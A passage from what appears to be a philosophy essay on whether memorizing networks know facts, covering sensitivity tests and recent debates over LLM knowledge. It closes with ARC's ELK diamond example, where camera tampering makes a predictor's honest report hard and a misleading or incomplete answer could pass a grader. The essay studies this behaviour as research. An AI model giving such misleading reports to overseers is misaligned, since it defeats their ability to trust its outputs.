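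A stored answer like this is safe only while the fact is unlikely to change soon. In 2018 it was safe as long as nobody was about to rename the city. It stopped being safe shortly before the change, and the network had no way to detect that. The answer is arguably safe again today, since another renaming doesn't seem imminent. Yet the network is correct today only because Kazakhstan reversed a name change that the network never stored, so it resembles a stopped clock.

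Whether the answer is sensitive depends on whether the training data also changes in the imagined world. If the data stays fixed, the network would have answered "Astana" whatever the capital's name was, so its answer isn't sensitive at any date, and neither is any other stored fact that could have been otherwise. Holding the data fixed makes the test too strict, because it also denies knowledge to people who learned their capitals at school and haven't checked since.

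The verdicts are more plausible if the data change along with the fact. If the city had had a different name when people were writing the texts, they would have used that name and the network would have learned it. So the answer was sensitive in 2018, but it no longer is, because the 2018 texts would have been the same even if Kazakhstan had kept the name Nur-Sultan in 2022.

The person who no longer looks at the sign raises the same problem. Even in 2018, the closest world where the city has a different name may be one where the government renamed it last week, after the data were complete. Getting the better verdicts requires stipulating that the name changed early enough for the data to include the change. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies sensitivity to the believer's reasons, but this doesn't avoid the problem. A network's reasons would presumably be its training texts,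 and whether those would have been different also depends on when the name changed.

It may be better to split the condition in two. The data should have varied with the fact when people collected them, and the fact should not have changed since, or been likely to. On this test, the network knew the name of Kazakhstan's capital in 2018 but does not know it now. Some people will find the second half too harsh, because many would say that a traveller who spent 2019 to 2022 on a remote island and came home saying "Astana" knows the capital.

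### The dispute about language models

Philosophers disagree about whether any language model knows anything, and much of their disagreement has little to do with memorizing. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the most generous position, that sophisticated models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments that start from low-level details of computation, calling this the "Just an X" fallacy. "It is just a lookup table" seems to be such an argument. But this detail matters for the arithmetic network, because it determines how the network will answer 8,900 other questions.

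In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that outputs need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a network that outputs "13" has not said that 58 + 68 is 13. But the argument applies equally to a network that learned the rule, so it can't explain why memorizing would be worse. It also doesn't rule out knowledge that isn't expressed in words, since a dog can know where its bowl is without saying anything meaningful.

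Krzanowski (2026) objects to attributing knowledge to these systems in the traditional sense of justified true belief, and contrasts statistical correlations in language with human agency. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also denies that language models have beliefs, but proposes judging their outputs as claims to knowledge anyway. A model that outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, regardless of its internal states. This approach handles the memorizer well, since it locates the fault in giving every answer with the same confidence when the answers to stored pairs have good support and the rest have none.

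Whether people can learn from such a system is a separate question. Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so people can't gain knowledge by trusting it. This doesn't settle what the system itself knows, as the memorizer shows. A user who asks it about random pairs gets a right answer less than a third of the time and can't tell which answers are right, so the user learns nothing by trusting it, though a list of the training pairs would help greatly. The network may nevertheless know the stored sums. A dictionary is the opposite case, since people can learn from it although it probably knows nothing itself.

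### What a memorizing predictor could honestly report

Such a list would also be useful in ARC's guarded diamond example. Suppose the predictor has no general grasp of vaults or cameras. It forecasts the video by finding the recorded case that best matches the planned actions and replaying what the camera showed. In case 412, a thief tampered with the camera and took the diamond, but the screen kept showing a diamond. A new plan matches case 412, and the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen.

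The ELK report's criteria apply to this predictor much as they do to the arithmetic network. Its match with case 412 causes the accurate forecast, and matches like that one are correlated with tampering among the recorded cases. The correlation is probably not *robust*, since a new method of tampering would match none of them.

The content of an honest report depends on what the predictor stored. If it stored only actions and video, nothing in it distinguishes a diamond from a picture of one. If asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, it would mislead people by saying yes, but it has no basis for saying no. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty requires the agent's best guess according to its own causal model, but this model has no variable for the diamond, so the definition gives no answer here. A reporter that could only choose between "yes" and "no" would have to make up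 an answer, like the probes that classified invented cities as real or misplaced. The honest answer is that the plan resembles case 412, that the camera showed a diamond in that case, and that the predictor has no information about the diamond itself.

If the records also included later inspections, the predictor's output could include that inspectors found the vault empty after case 412. With several matching cases, it could include a proportion, for example that the diamond was missing in four out of five. The output would still describe only past cases, and people would have to judge whether the new plan was similar enough for the same thing to happen again.

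Even the thinner report could be valuable. If nobody noticed the theft in case 412, investigators would learn from the match where to look. Such a report is hard to produce, because a trained network doesn't keep its cases in numbered files, and finding out which examples an answer depends on can require training the network repeatedly.

Such reports would be honest only if the predictor really worked by matching. If it also forecast the video accurately for kinds of tampering absent from its records, that would be good evidence that it had learned something about cameras and thieves. An answer that mentioned only case 412 would then leave out what people most needed to hear, and a grader who could see only the video might still accept it.
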